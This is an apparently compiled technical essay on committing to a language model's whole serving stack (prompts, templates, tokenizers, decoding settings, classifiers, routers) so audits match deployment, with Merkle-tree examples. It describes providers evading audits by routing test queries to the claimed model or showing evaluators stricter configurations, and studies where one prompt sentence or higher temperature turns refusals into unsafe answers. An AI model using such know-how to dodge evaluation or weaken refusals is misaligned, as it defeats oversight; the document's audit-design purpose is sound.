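# Binding the Full AI Serving Stack Beyond Model Weights

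## What a commitment to model weights leaves open

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally don't change afterwards. Most people and businesses that use these models never have the weights. They send requests to a provider, which runs the model and returns text, and they can't reliably tell from the text which model wrote it.

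As a partial remedy, a provider can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model weights, which is a short value computed from them. After that, it cannot present other weights as the originals to anyone who checks, and an outside evaluator who tested the committed weights can identify which weights it tested. But customers' requests pass through a serving stack, which is everything between request and response: the weights, the instructions and templates around the customer's words, the rules for picking each next word, safety filters, routing, retrieved documents, tools, and the code joining them. A provider can keep the committed weights and still change what customers receive by changing any other part of the stack.

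### One request to a bank's chatbot

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional assistant, BankGPT, which a retail bank offers its customers for mortgage questions. The bank takes a model from an outside provider and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Suppose a customer asks whether they can afford a $300,000 mortgage on their salary. In a typical arrangement, the request goes through these steps.

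1. Routing. A feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for some users only, determines whether this customer gets the assistant at all. A router, which is a rule or a model that decides which model answers a request, then picks a model and a server.
2. Prompt assembly. Software collects the system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see), the conversation so far and the new question. A chat template arranges them into the single text that the model reads.
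3. Tokenization. The tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number.
4. The forward pass. The model runs those numbers through its weights and computes a score for every token that could come next. This is the only step that a weight commitment fixes.
5. Sampling. Decoding parameters such as temperature, which makes the choice more or less varied, turn the scores into one chosen token. The token joins the text, and the forward pass and sampling repeat until a stopping rule applies.
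6. Tool calls. If the model's output asks for today's interest rates, the scaffold, which is the program that runs the model's loop, looks them up in the bank's product catalog, adds them to the text and runs the model again.
7. Output filtering. A safety classifier reads the draft answer and passes it, blocks it or replaces it with a stock reply.

Weights alone do not fully determine even the output of a forward pass, because models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every operation. In *Sable*, a paper on proving a model's computations, Solberg (2026) points out that the results vary with the GPU program, the number of requests a server handles together and the order of additions, and that one changed token changes every later one. When Solberg rebuilt an open model in exact integer arithmetic, its most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of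 positions in a standard test text. That conversion is a more drastic change than switching servers, but it shows that identifying a model requires specifying its arithmetic as well as its weights.

In the BankGPT story, a customer follows the assistant's advice and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income. To find out what happened, the bank has to know which fine-tuned version answered, which prompt templates, decoding settings and feature flags were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. A weight commitment helps only with the first of these. Ojewale and colleagues note that in many current deployments the rest of the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, logs and email threads.

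### Why fixed weights fix no answer

Solberg writes verifiable inference as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. A deployed product needs two more arguments:

y = F(W, C, x, r, D)

Here x is only what the user typed. C is the configuration, which is everything the provider sets in the serving stack other than the weights, and D is outside data, such as the interest rates in the catalog at that moment.

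If W is fixed but C is free, the provider can still return any text. For any text s, there is a configuration whose output filter discards the model's draft and returns s, so F gives s for every x, r and D. This construction is crude, but milder ones have the same effect. A system prompt can dictate the substance of a reply, and a router can send the request to different weights, in which case W has no influence on y.

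Fixing both W and C determines the rule that produces an answer from a question, a random seed and outside data. It does not determine the answer y itself, because sampling depends on the seed r and the catalog lookup depends on the data D. An evaluator of the whole product has tested that rule, so it is the natural thing for an audit to check.

People who build proof systems have encountered the same problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving single responses from commercial services, commits to a configuration with fourteen entries, including the weights, number format, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule. Everything apart from the weights is small, so size is no reason to leave it out. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". Their prototype publishes digests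 of the main weight matrices and some scaling data, and leaves a separate registry to bind the tokenizer revision, the decoding policy and the version of the underlying software.

### The cryptographic tools

Most methods for binding the other components use hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. NIST, the US standards agency, requires approved hash functions to have two properties: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a new digest specified in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same digest. The second property makes a digest binding, because a provider that has published the digest of one system prompt cannot feasibly produce a different prompt later that matches it.

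However, a plain digest does not reliably hide the data, because a rival who suspects what the system prompt contains can hash the guess and compare the result with the digest. To make the commitment hiding as well, the provider joins the data to a long random string called a salt, hashes the two together and keeps both private. It opens the commitment by showing both to an auditor.

A serving stack has many parts, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with one value. The provider hashes each part, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Changing any part changes the root. To show that one part belongs under a published root, the provider reveals that part and one neighboring digest per level, or ten digests for 1,024 parts. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* gives the best-known use, transparency logs of websites' security certificates.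 These logs are public, append-only records in which nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed.

None of this shows what a computer is doing, but two quite different tools can. One is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated machine whose processor measures the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key held in the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Song objects that this shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and to the hardware's resistance to leaks, and that it ties the scheme to particular processors.

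A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. It convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual form for language models. The checker holds the model's public architecture, the prompt, the response and the commitment, and accepts only if some set of weights opens the commitment and produces that response. A provider that commits to a poor model can still give a valid proof that it used that model, so the evaluator has to have tested the same committed model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and they do not yet hide the weights.

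NIST's post-quantum standards are the prudent choice for signatures on any cryptographic record that has to last. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but none in those standards.

### Published, running, and used for this response

A provider can make three claims about a configuration, and they call for different evidence.

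A provider can claim to have published the configuration. A signed configuration manifest that lists every committed component with its version and digest is enough to prove this. An entry in a transparency log adds a date, but neither the manifest nor the log entry shows what the provider's machines do.

An attestation can support a provider's claim to be running the configuration, but only for one machine at one time. A large provider has many machines and decides which one answers each request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem for audits that rely on special test queries. A dishonest provider could recognize those queries and send them to the model it claims to serve, while giving ordinary customers a different model.

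Finally, a provider can claim that this particular response came from the configuration. Evidence for this claim is called response binding, and it is the hardest kind to supply. Song aims to supply it with a proof that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the committed configuration, within stated tolerances, and yields the response. The design does not prove that what external tools returned was true, and its first version also does not cover content from separate models such as external safety classifiers.

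How much of this anyone needs depends on the dispute. A regulator who wants to know whether last spring's evaluation still applies might accept good evidence about what the provider's machines are running, but the customer with the unsuitable mortgage needs evidence about a specific answer given on a specific day.

### Who might cheat, and who merely errs

The most obvious motive for cheating is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a provider that bills for a large model but serves a smaller one, or a quantized copy with weights stored at lower precision. The provider can also do this for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a statistical test for such substitution, treats a low substitution rate as the hard and economically relevant case, because it saves money while leaving most responses unchanged.

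A provider could save money in several ways without breaking a commitment to the model weights. Song's catalog of realistic cheats includes dropping earlier parts of a conversation, changing the hidden prompt or template, lowering the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers) and replaying a stored answer to a similar question.

Tests for model substitution cannot be relied on to detect configuration changes either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that estimates what share of responses comes from a different model. The estimate was 53% when the base model was different, but only 4%, barely above the false-alarm level, when the only change was to a neighboring temperature setting. This is by design, so that honest hosts can tune their settings without being flagged for fraud. A clean result from such an audit is therefore no evidence that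 the configuration stayed the same.

Providers also have motives other than cost. A provider facing a safety evaluation has a reason to show the evaluator a stricter configuration than the public gets. Insiders can also make changes on their own. When xAI's chatbot Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, the company attributed the episode to an employee who had circumvented its code review.

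Many of the documented problems look like honest mistakes. Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Another was a fault in compiled code for choosing among the most likely tokens. xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts in July 2025 on an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

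The clearest case is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, which describes three changes to the company's programming assistant. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. The changes looked to users like a general decline because each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic could confirm internally that its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) was unaffected, but its customers had to take its word for this.

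Commitments would help with error, though less than with fraud. A public record of configuration digests would have shown outsiders that something changed on those three dates. It would not have prevented the bug, because a commitment is valid even if the code is faulty, and this bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests.

### The missing link between evaluation and deployment

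This would matter less if outsiders could already connect a published safety evaluation to the system that answers them, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) found no such connection.

They call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. They sort changes into three layers. The model layer covers new weights, including quantized ones. The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing, tokenizers and compute limits. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and model swaps mid-session. They argue that current governance rules apply mostly to the model layer, while many changes after release happen in the other two.

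The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for developers, worth up to 37 points, and four more for hosts, which are companies that serve other developers' models. It covers nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts. One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited whether the more than 270 entries of cited evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the companies. The developers averaged 16.4 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

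The individual counts are more informative than the average. In the table, a snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time.

| What the developer offers publicly | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 |
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documented identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
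| A central map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a pinned, callable snapshot | 1 (in part) |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the system behind it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

The developers publish evaluations and label their models, but outsiders have no way to match the two. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots, and the report does not specify which snapshot the scores describe. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic received the only partial mark for naming the snapshot it tested, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. The name an API returns is also the provider's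 own assertion, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism that ties it to the weights, system prompt and classifiers actually in use.

The point totals rely on a single rater, which is a weakness, and they also include matters like notice periods for retiring old models. The zeros are more reliable because the two researchers treated each one as a claim to refute and searched documentation, archived pages and software references for a counterexample. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a zero is not evidence that a company swaps anything.

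Among the hosts, Replicate comes closest to a commitment. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions callable. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that an evaluation can be bound to a fixed version in production. That is true at least for the claim about publication, but a customer who calls a version by its hash still has to trust that Replicate's machines loaded that version.

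*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached the same result with a different sample. It covers the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts, and none of the thirteen meets its full standard for a chain of custody. That standard requires a versioned evaluated model, a served-version identifier visible through the API, and a clear account of which behavioral changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old safety claims. The study also ran four small probes of live systems, which examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, differences between endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated deterministic queries over 30 days. Behavior varied across response type, serving context, language and time, and outsiders could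 not cleanly attribute the variation to a cause without a public tie to an evaluated version.

The June 2026 LessWrong post *The name is not the model* compares one Gemini model served through Google's own API and through the reseller OpenRouter. Both routes received the same 100 harmful requests at the same time, with the same visible settings. Eleven AI graders judged the answers harmful for a median of 12% of requests on Google's route and 57% on OpenRouter's. Two routes within OpenRouter also differed markedly, although both reported the same dated version string. The result comes from one author testing one model name, mostly with one sample per request, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The author could not tell from outside whether the cause was different weights, a hidden instruction or some other setting.

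## Which parts of the serving stack change behavior

The OpenRouter comparison does not show which part of the stack made the answers more harmful, because several parts may have differed at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding the weights fixed, changing one part and measuring the result. Such experiments help show how far a provider can depart from the audited configuration (the exact set of components an evaluator tested) before the evaluator's conclusion stops applying. Most use small open models and narrow tests, so the effects may differ in size in a large commercial product.

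### System prompts

The model processes the system prompt as tokens, like the rest of its input, and those tokens influence every later one. Editing the system prompt takes seconds and requires no training.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) measured how much one sentence in a system prompt can change a model's behavior. Each of 100 short scenarios lists three recent harmful decisions, such as paying for a leaked exam, and then offers two safe and two unsafe next actions. Seventeen models from six providers chose an action under two system prompts, which were identical except that one included a sentence requiring behavior consistent with the earlier history. Without that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action. With it, they did so in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Smaller models from the same companies changed much less (Claude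 Haiku 4.5 went from 0% to 14%), so a test on a small model is a poor guide to the behavior of a larger one from the same company.

In a control experiment where the earlier decisions were all safe, every model given the same sentence made unsafe choices at most 8% of the time. This result matters just as much for deciding what to commit, because a reviewer who tried the sentence on ordinary histories would have found almost no effect and approved it.

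The scenarios were hand-written and forced a choice, and the models answered at temperature 0 with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it, so the percentages don't predict how often a real agent would misbehave. They do show that the length of an edit doesn't indicate how much it matters. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 was about as short, and it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

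### Chat templates and tokenizers

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, write the input that a model receives as

p = τ(r(x))

where x is the user's message, r the chat template and τ the tokenizer. The weights operate only on p. Two services with the same weights but different templates are running the same model on different inputs.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight open chat models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with and without their templates. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and another model graded the replies. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% described feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. The direction was the same in all eight models. On factual questions, such as how an engine works, the models hardly mentioned themselves in either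 condition, so a test of only such questions would have missed the difference.

A provider is unlikely to make a change as large as removing a template, and how a model describes itself is only one aspect of its behavior. Such self-descriptions would matter a great deal, though, to an audit of whether a companion app claims to have feelings. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested a template written to strengthen safety, on one model from each of several families. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, the template raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%, and no model refused anything in a harmless test set. The test did not separate the template's effect from the system prompt's. The paper concludes that providers should control who writes templates and where they come from, rather than limit what templates can do.

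The argument for binding the tokenizer is based on how tokenizers work, not on an experiment. During training, a model learns what each token number stands for. If a provider renumbers the tokens, the output will probably be gibberish, which users would notice. Subtler changes are more worrying. Changing how the tokenizer splits unusual characters, or how it treats the markers that separate the system prompt from the user message, could leave ordinary conversations intact and affect only the strange inputs that attackers use. Changes to how text is split would also change how much text fits within limits counted in tokens, such as the maximum length of an answer.

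### Decoding parameters

The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two first tokens are plausible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The model then begins the harmful answer 2% of the time at a temperature (T) of 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, never begins it. Truncation settings can also prevent it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1 the refusal token already has 88%, so a top-p of 0.8 would leave only the refusal.

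*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured this without relying on random samples. BEAVER follows a model's most probable continuations, runs an automatic check on each finished response and adds up the probabilities, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on how often the model passes. A prompt counts as risky if the bounds prove that the model passes less than 90% of the time, safe if they prove that it passes at least 90% of the time, and open otherwise. The main tests used the model's unmodified probabilities (T = 1). The team then reran Qwen3-4B, a small open chat model, under other settings, with 300 adversarial prompts per task.

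| Decoding | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| T = 0.75 | 102 / 100 / 98 | 45 / 170 / 85 |
| T = 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 hardly changes the number of risky prompts for code and modestly reduces it for toxicity. Greedy decoding makes a clearer difference. At least 18 coding prompts and 21 toxicity prompts are risky at temperature 1 but safe under greedy decoding, so an evaluator who tested only the greedy response would have judged them all safe. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees at temperature 1 do not cover other decoding settings.

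Refusals are less reliable at higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues gave seven open models 2,650 prompts and found that, on average, 91.9% of the refusals each model gave under greedy decoding persisted at T = 2. With ten attempts per prompt, however, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer. Not every lost refusal is a failure, because some of those prompts were harmless and the model should have answered them.

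The temperature at which unsafe answers become more common differs between models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave unsafe answers 3.0% to 3.9% of the time at the four temperatures tested from 0 to 1, and 8.3% of the time at 1.3. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), two safety-tuned reasoning models gave sharply more harmful answers on one benchmark at temperatures above 0.8. Changing top-p and top-k had milder effects.

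Work on the branching factor seems at first to conflict with all this. The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step of a response. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation with a chapter that builds on the paper *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), defines it as

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy (total uncertainty) of the whole response and N its length in tokens. Alignment tuning, which turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant, typically lowered B by a factor of two to five. With fewer plausible tokens to choose from, the sampling method should matter less. To test this, Yang moved several models from T = 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to T = 1 with no truncation and measured accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Llama-3-70B, a base model, lost 18.6% of its accuracy, and its aligned version only 3.3%. For the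 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 the losses were 31.5% and 19.8%. Yang's summary that aligned models typically vary by less than 10% therefore fits the large model but not the small one.

The two sets of results are compatible. Yang found that aligned models are less sensitive than base models, which still allows some sensitivity, and Qwen3-4B's risky counts also moved little over a similar range of temperatures. A branching factor also averages over every token, whereas a safety failure can depend on one. For example, a 100-token response might have 99 certain tokens and one 80/20 choice between refusing and complying. Its entropy is about 0.5, so its branching factor is B = exp(0.5/100) ≈ 1.005, which looks almost deterministic. Yet the model complies 20% of the time at that setting and never under greedy decoding. An auditor can therefore accept a range of temperatures more readily for a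 claim about average accuracy than for one about rare harmful answers.

Committing to decoding settings can also reduce the computation an audit requires. With T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, BEAVER used 305 forward passes per coding prompt instead of 1,134 and left 9 prompts unresolved instead of 144.

### Reasoning budgets and context truncation

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and the reasoning budget limits how many. A truncation rule determines which parts of a long conversation the model still reads. Both settings change the text that precedes the answer.

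The Claude Code bug that kept clearing old reasoning was an accidental test of truncation, since the layer that runs the model was unaffected. Anthropic had wanted to reduce the wait for users returning to a session after more than an hour, but the bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the symptoms users reported varied widely depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Two other changes overlapped with this one, so the complaints cannot be used to isolate its effect.

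Wadhwa and colleagues have more controlled evidence that the reasoning text matters. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds on the risk of the answer after each chain. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, even though the weights and the prompt stayed the same. With a Qwen reasoning model, this happened for five coding prompts and no toxicity prompts. The experiment did not vary the budget, but a budget works by cutting or extending this text.

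The same goes for the record of an agent's earlier actions. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios with the consistency sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unsafe action 44% of the time when one of the three earlier actions was unsafe, and 98% of the time when two were. A rule that drops the oldest turns changes the mix of safe and unsafe actions in the record, so it could make the agent safer or less safe.

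Many providers offer effort levels with names like "high" instead of a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate guidance on calibrating effort for that model and on handling instructions written for earlier ones. A manifest entry therefore has to identify the model version and the code that turns the effort level's name into a limit, as well as the name itself.

### Input and output classifiers

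An input classifier reads the user's request before the model does, and an output classifier reads the draft answer. Some output classifiers score the text after every token and can stop the answer midway. If the provider can freely change the output classifier, a commitment to everything else is worthless, as the example of the filter that replaces every answer showed.

The cleanest test would be to run the same product with and without its safeguards. Howard and colleagues come close by comparing models with and without an input classifier. Their software used greedy decoding to answer requests that the classifier flagged, rather than blocking them, and sampled at high temperature for the rest. With no classifier, Qwen3.8-27B at T = 2 still refused 84.0% of the jailbreak prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. This rose to 91.0% with Llama Guard 4 and 96.2% with Shieldstral. But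 on a second benchmark, Shieldstral flagged 42% of the prompts that the model would normally have answered, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 4. A product that blocked flagged requests would have refused all of these. So replacing one reputable classifier with another can overturn a conclusion about safety or usefulness, even though the product still has an input filter.

A classifier's cutoff also affects its results. In an earlier version of their toxicity test, Wadhwa and colleagues graded responses with a classifier called Detoxify. When they raised its cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318, although the model and the classifier's weights stayed the same. They used Detoxify for grading, not as a product's filter, but what a filter blocks can depend on a cutoff in the same way. A provider that commits to a classifier's weights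 but not its cutoff could set the cutoff so high that the classifier never blocks anything.

Evaluators also need to specify whether the classifiers were on during the audit. Abraham and Bucknall noted that some of Anthropic's published figures on dangerous capabilities include versions without safeguards. Such a figure would still be valid if the provider switched its classifiers off, but a refusal rate measured with them on would no longer apply.

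### A rule for deciding what to bind

A component needs binding if a permitted change to it could overturn the audited conclusion. Suppose that the conclusion is that some measured quantity q, such as the share of unsafe answers, is at most a limit L. Let P_i be the set of values that the provider may give component i without a new audit. Component i passes if

q(W, C) ≤ L for every v in P_i

where C is the configuration with component i set to v and the other components set to any values that they are permitted to take. The last condition is there because components interact. The consistency sentence was nearly harmless with safe histories and decisive with unsafe ones, and an input classifier contributes more at high temperatures, where the model loses more of its own refusals.

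If the provider may change a component in any way at all, almost every component fails this test. Binding narrows P_i until the component passes, and there are four ways to treat a component:

- Commit the value. The provider promises one exact template or classifier, and P_i has a single member.
- Commit a rule and record the value for each request. This suits anything that has to vary, such as today's date in a system prompt.
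- Commit a range. This suits numerical settings when the evaluator has tested enough points across the range.
- Only record the value. This is enough when no permitted change could alter the conclusion, though the record may help to explain a particular answer later.

The OLMo results show why the choice depends on the audit's conclusion as well as the component. If the audit found that the rate of unsafe answers stays below 5%, a committed range from T = 0 to T = 1 is reasonable, because the rate was below 4% at every tested setting in that range. The same range would not support a claim of "below 3.5%", because the rate was 3.9% at T = 0 and 3.7% at T = 0.3. Differences this small could also be noise, so an evaluator should require a margin between the measured rate and the limit.

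The table applies the rule to an audit of how often a chat product gives unsafe answers. The entries for routers, retrieval and agent code are only a starting point, since these components have their own complications.

| Component | What a change could do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Alter every score | Commit the value |
| System prompt, fixed text | Move unsafe choices from 0% to over 90% with one sentence | Commit the value |
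| System prompt, fields such as date or location | Usually little, but a free-text field could hold any instruction | Commit a rule, record the value |
| Chat template | Change refusals and how the model describes itself | Commit the value |
| Tokenizer | Change the model's input and every limit counted in tokens | Commit the value |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Little within a tested range, lost refusals above it | Commit a range, record the value |
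| Random seed | Let a provider that picks seeds favor some answers | Commit a rule, record the value |
| Reasoning budget | Change the reasoning that precedes an answer | Commit a range for each effort level, record the value |
| Context truncation | Remove instructions or earlier actions | Commit a rule, record what it removed |
| Maximum answer length | Allow harmful text beyond the length tested | Commit a range |
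| Input classifier and its cutoff | Change which requests reach the model | Commit both values |
| Output classifier, its cutoff and stock replies | Replace any answer | Commit all the values |
| Router | Send the request to other weights | Commit a rule, record the choice |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Introduce new facts or instructions | Commit a rule, record the content |
| Scaffold and serving code | Override any of the other settings | Commit the value |
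| Server load and number of requests handled together | Change individual tokens through rounding | Only record |
| Fonts and page layout | Nothing that the model reads or writes | Only record |

Server load, the least obvious entry, can affect rounding and so change the wording of an individual answer. A customer who disputes one answer may need to know about this effect, but it matters much less for a rate measured over many prompts. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared near-identical runs, small variations in the served probabilities changed the category of only 3 to 6 prompts out of 300.

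### How much to commit

The best argument for committing everything is that some of these judgments could be wrong. If only the material parts are committed, someone, usually the provider, has to decide in advance which parts are material. Anthropic's staff had no reason to think a change that shortened a wait would threaten quality, and the change passed their reviews and tests. A careful outsider could make the same kind of mistake with the consistency sentence. Any exemption also helps a dishonest provider, which needs only one uncommitted part that can change the answer.

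The opposing argument is that a commitment to everything breaks constantly. Correcting a typo in a system prompt changes its digest, just as a complete rewrite would. A provider that edits its prompts every week would spend most of the year outside its audited configuration, and customers alerted to every typo fix would soon ignore the alerts. The provider might also delay an urgent repair to a safety filter because the repair would void the audit. Much of this disruption comes from volatile configuration, the committed parts that change often, such as prompts and sampling settings. Stable configuration, such as the tokenizer, normally changes only with the weights, so committing to all of it causes relatively little disruption.

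Much of this dispute goes away if publishing a commitment to a component does not also mean promising never to change it. The provider can include a digest of every component in its manifest with little effort, and promise stability only where the rule requires it. An edit to the page layout then leaves a record without voiding anything, and an auditor who doubts that the edit was harmless can ask to see what changed.

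System prompts remain difficult because they change often and had the largest measured effect. A provider and its evaluator could agree to permit typo corrections, but they would need a definition of a typo that excludes a misplaced "not". It may be better to rerun the relevant tests after each edit than to argue about whether the edit matters. This is already practical for some models when software can check the property being tested. BEAVER verified all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes, using a single GPU for all but the largest model. However, it requires the model's token probabilities, so for a closed model the provider would have to run the test or give an auditor access. The coding and toxicity tests also stopped at 32 tokens per answer, far fewer than in most answers from a deployed assistant.

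## Committing to many components at once

A provider can easily add a component to a manifest, but what the manifest proves depends on how the provider computes the digests. If two different configurations can have the same digest, the provider can switch between them without breaking its commitment. Security reviewers found a flaw of this kind in a WhatsApp feature that Meta was preparing to launch.

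### Building the tree

A provider can commit to a whole configuration in five steps.

1. List every component.
2. Encode each one as a string of bytes, using a rule that anyone who checks the manifest can repeat exactly.
3. Put a label for the component's purpose, such as "system prompt, version 1", in front of the bytes and hash the whole string. The result is called a leaf. If the component is secret, a salt goes into the same hash.
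4. Combine the leaves into a Merkle tree.
5. Sign the root and publish it.

Suppose the bank behind BankGPT commits to eight components.

| Leaf | Component | Content |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weights | The fine-tuned weight files |
| L2 | Number format | 16-bit |
| L3 | Tokenizer | Vocabulary and splitting rules |
| L4 | Truncation rule | Drop the oldest turns beyond 100,000 tokens |
| L5 | Chat template | The template file |
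| L6 | System prompt | Standing instructions on mortgage advice |
| L7 | Decoding parameters | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 |
| L8 | Output classifier | Classifier weights, cutoff and stock replies |

With H for the hash function, the rest of the tree is:

A = H(L1, L2), B = H(L3, L4), C = H(L5, L6), D = H(L7, L8)

E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D)

R = H(E, F)

Now the bank adds a line to the system prompt. This changes L6, C, F and the root R. The other eleven of the tree's fifteen digests stay the same.

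An auditor who kept a copy of the tokenizer can check that the new root, R′, still commits to it. The bank sends three digests: L4, A and the new F′. The auditor hashes the saved tokenizer to get L3, then computes B from L3 and L4, E from A and B, and H(E, F′). If the result equals R′, the tokenizer is unchanged. The auditor learns this without seeing the new prompt or the weights.

The order of the leaves affects how easily an auditor can check for changes. The four components that rarely change are all under E, so an auditor who remembers E from last time needs only F′ to confirm that all four are unchanged. If the bank had put the system prompt next to the weights, every prompt edit would have changed E.

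The hashes higher up the tree need their own label, different from those of the leaves. Without one, a dishonest provider could concatenate L3 and L4 and present the result as the content of a single component, whose "leaf" would be B.

With eight components, the bank could just as well publish all the leaves in a signed list. A tree is useful when there are thousands of entries, or when the provider wants to show some of them to an auditor without revealing how the others have changed.

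### Two designs for language models

FlashProve-Next, the proof system described earlier, has a more complete list. Song defines a configuration as a tuple of fourteen entries, grouped here by what they fix.

| Entries | What they fix |
|---|---|
| Weights, number formats | The stored bits, and the scales and rules for reading them as numbers |
| Computation graph | Which operations the model performs and how they connect |
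| Tokenizer, preprocessing | How text, images and other media become the model's input |
| Templates, hidden injections | How the conversation is arranged, and what text the provider adds unseen |
| Sampling rule, sampling key | How the service picks each token, and the secret key behind its random numbers |
| Output constraints | How a format that the customer requires becomes a set of allowed tokens at each step |
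| Stopping rule | When the answer ends |
| Cost table, rounding tolerances, capability table | How much each operation counts in the proof, how much rounding error is acceptable, and which features the service supports |

The tolerances in the last row have to be fixed in advance, because a provider that could loosen them later could do less computation and pass off the resulting difference as rounding error. Even a committed tolerance can be looser than the hardware needs, so Song also sets a public upper limit on it.

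All fourteen entries are bound by one identifier:

model_id = H(label, salt, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg)

C_raw commits to the weights as the bit strings the provider deploys. C_W commits to the same weights decoded into the integers the proofs use, and a proof published with the identifier shows that the two versions match. C_cfg commits to the volatile configuration: the sampling key, sampling parameters, hidden prompts and templates.

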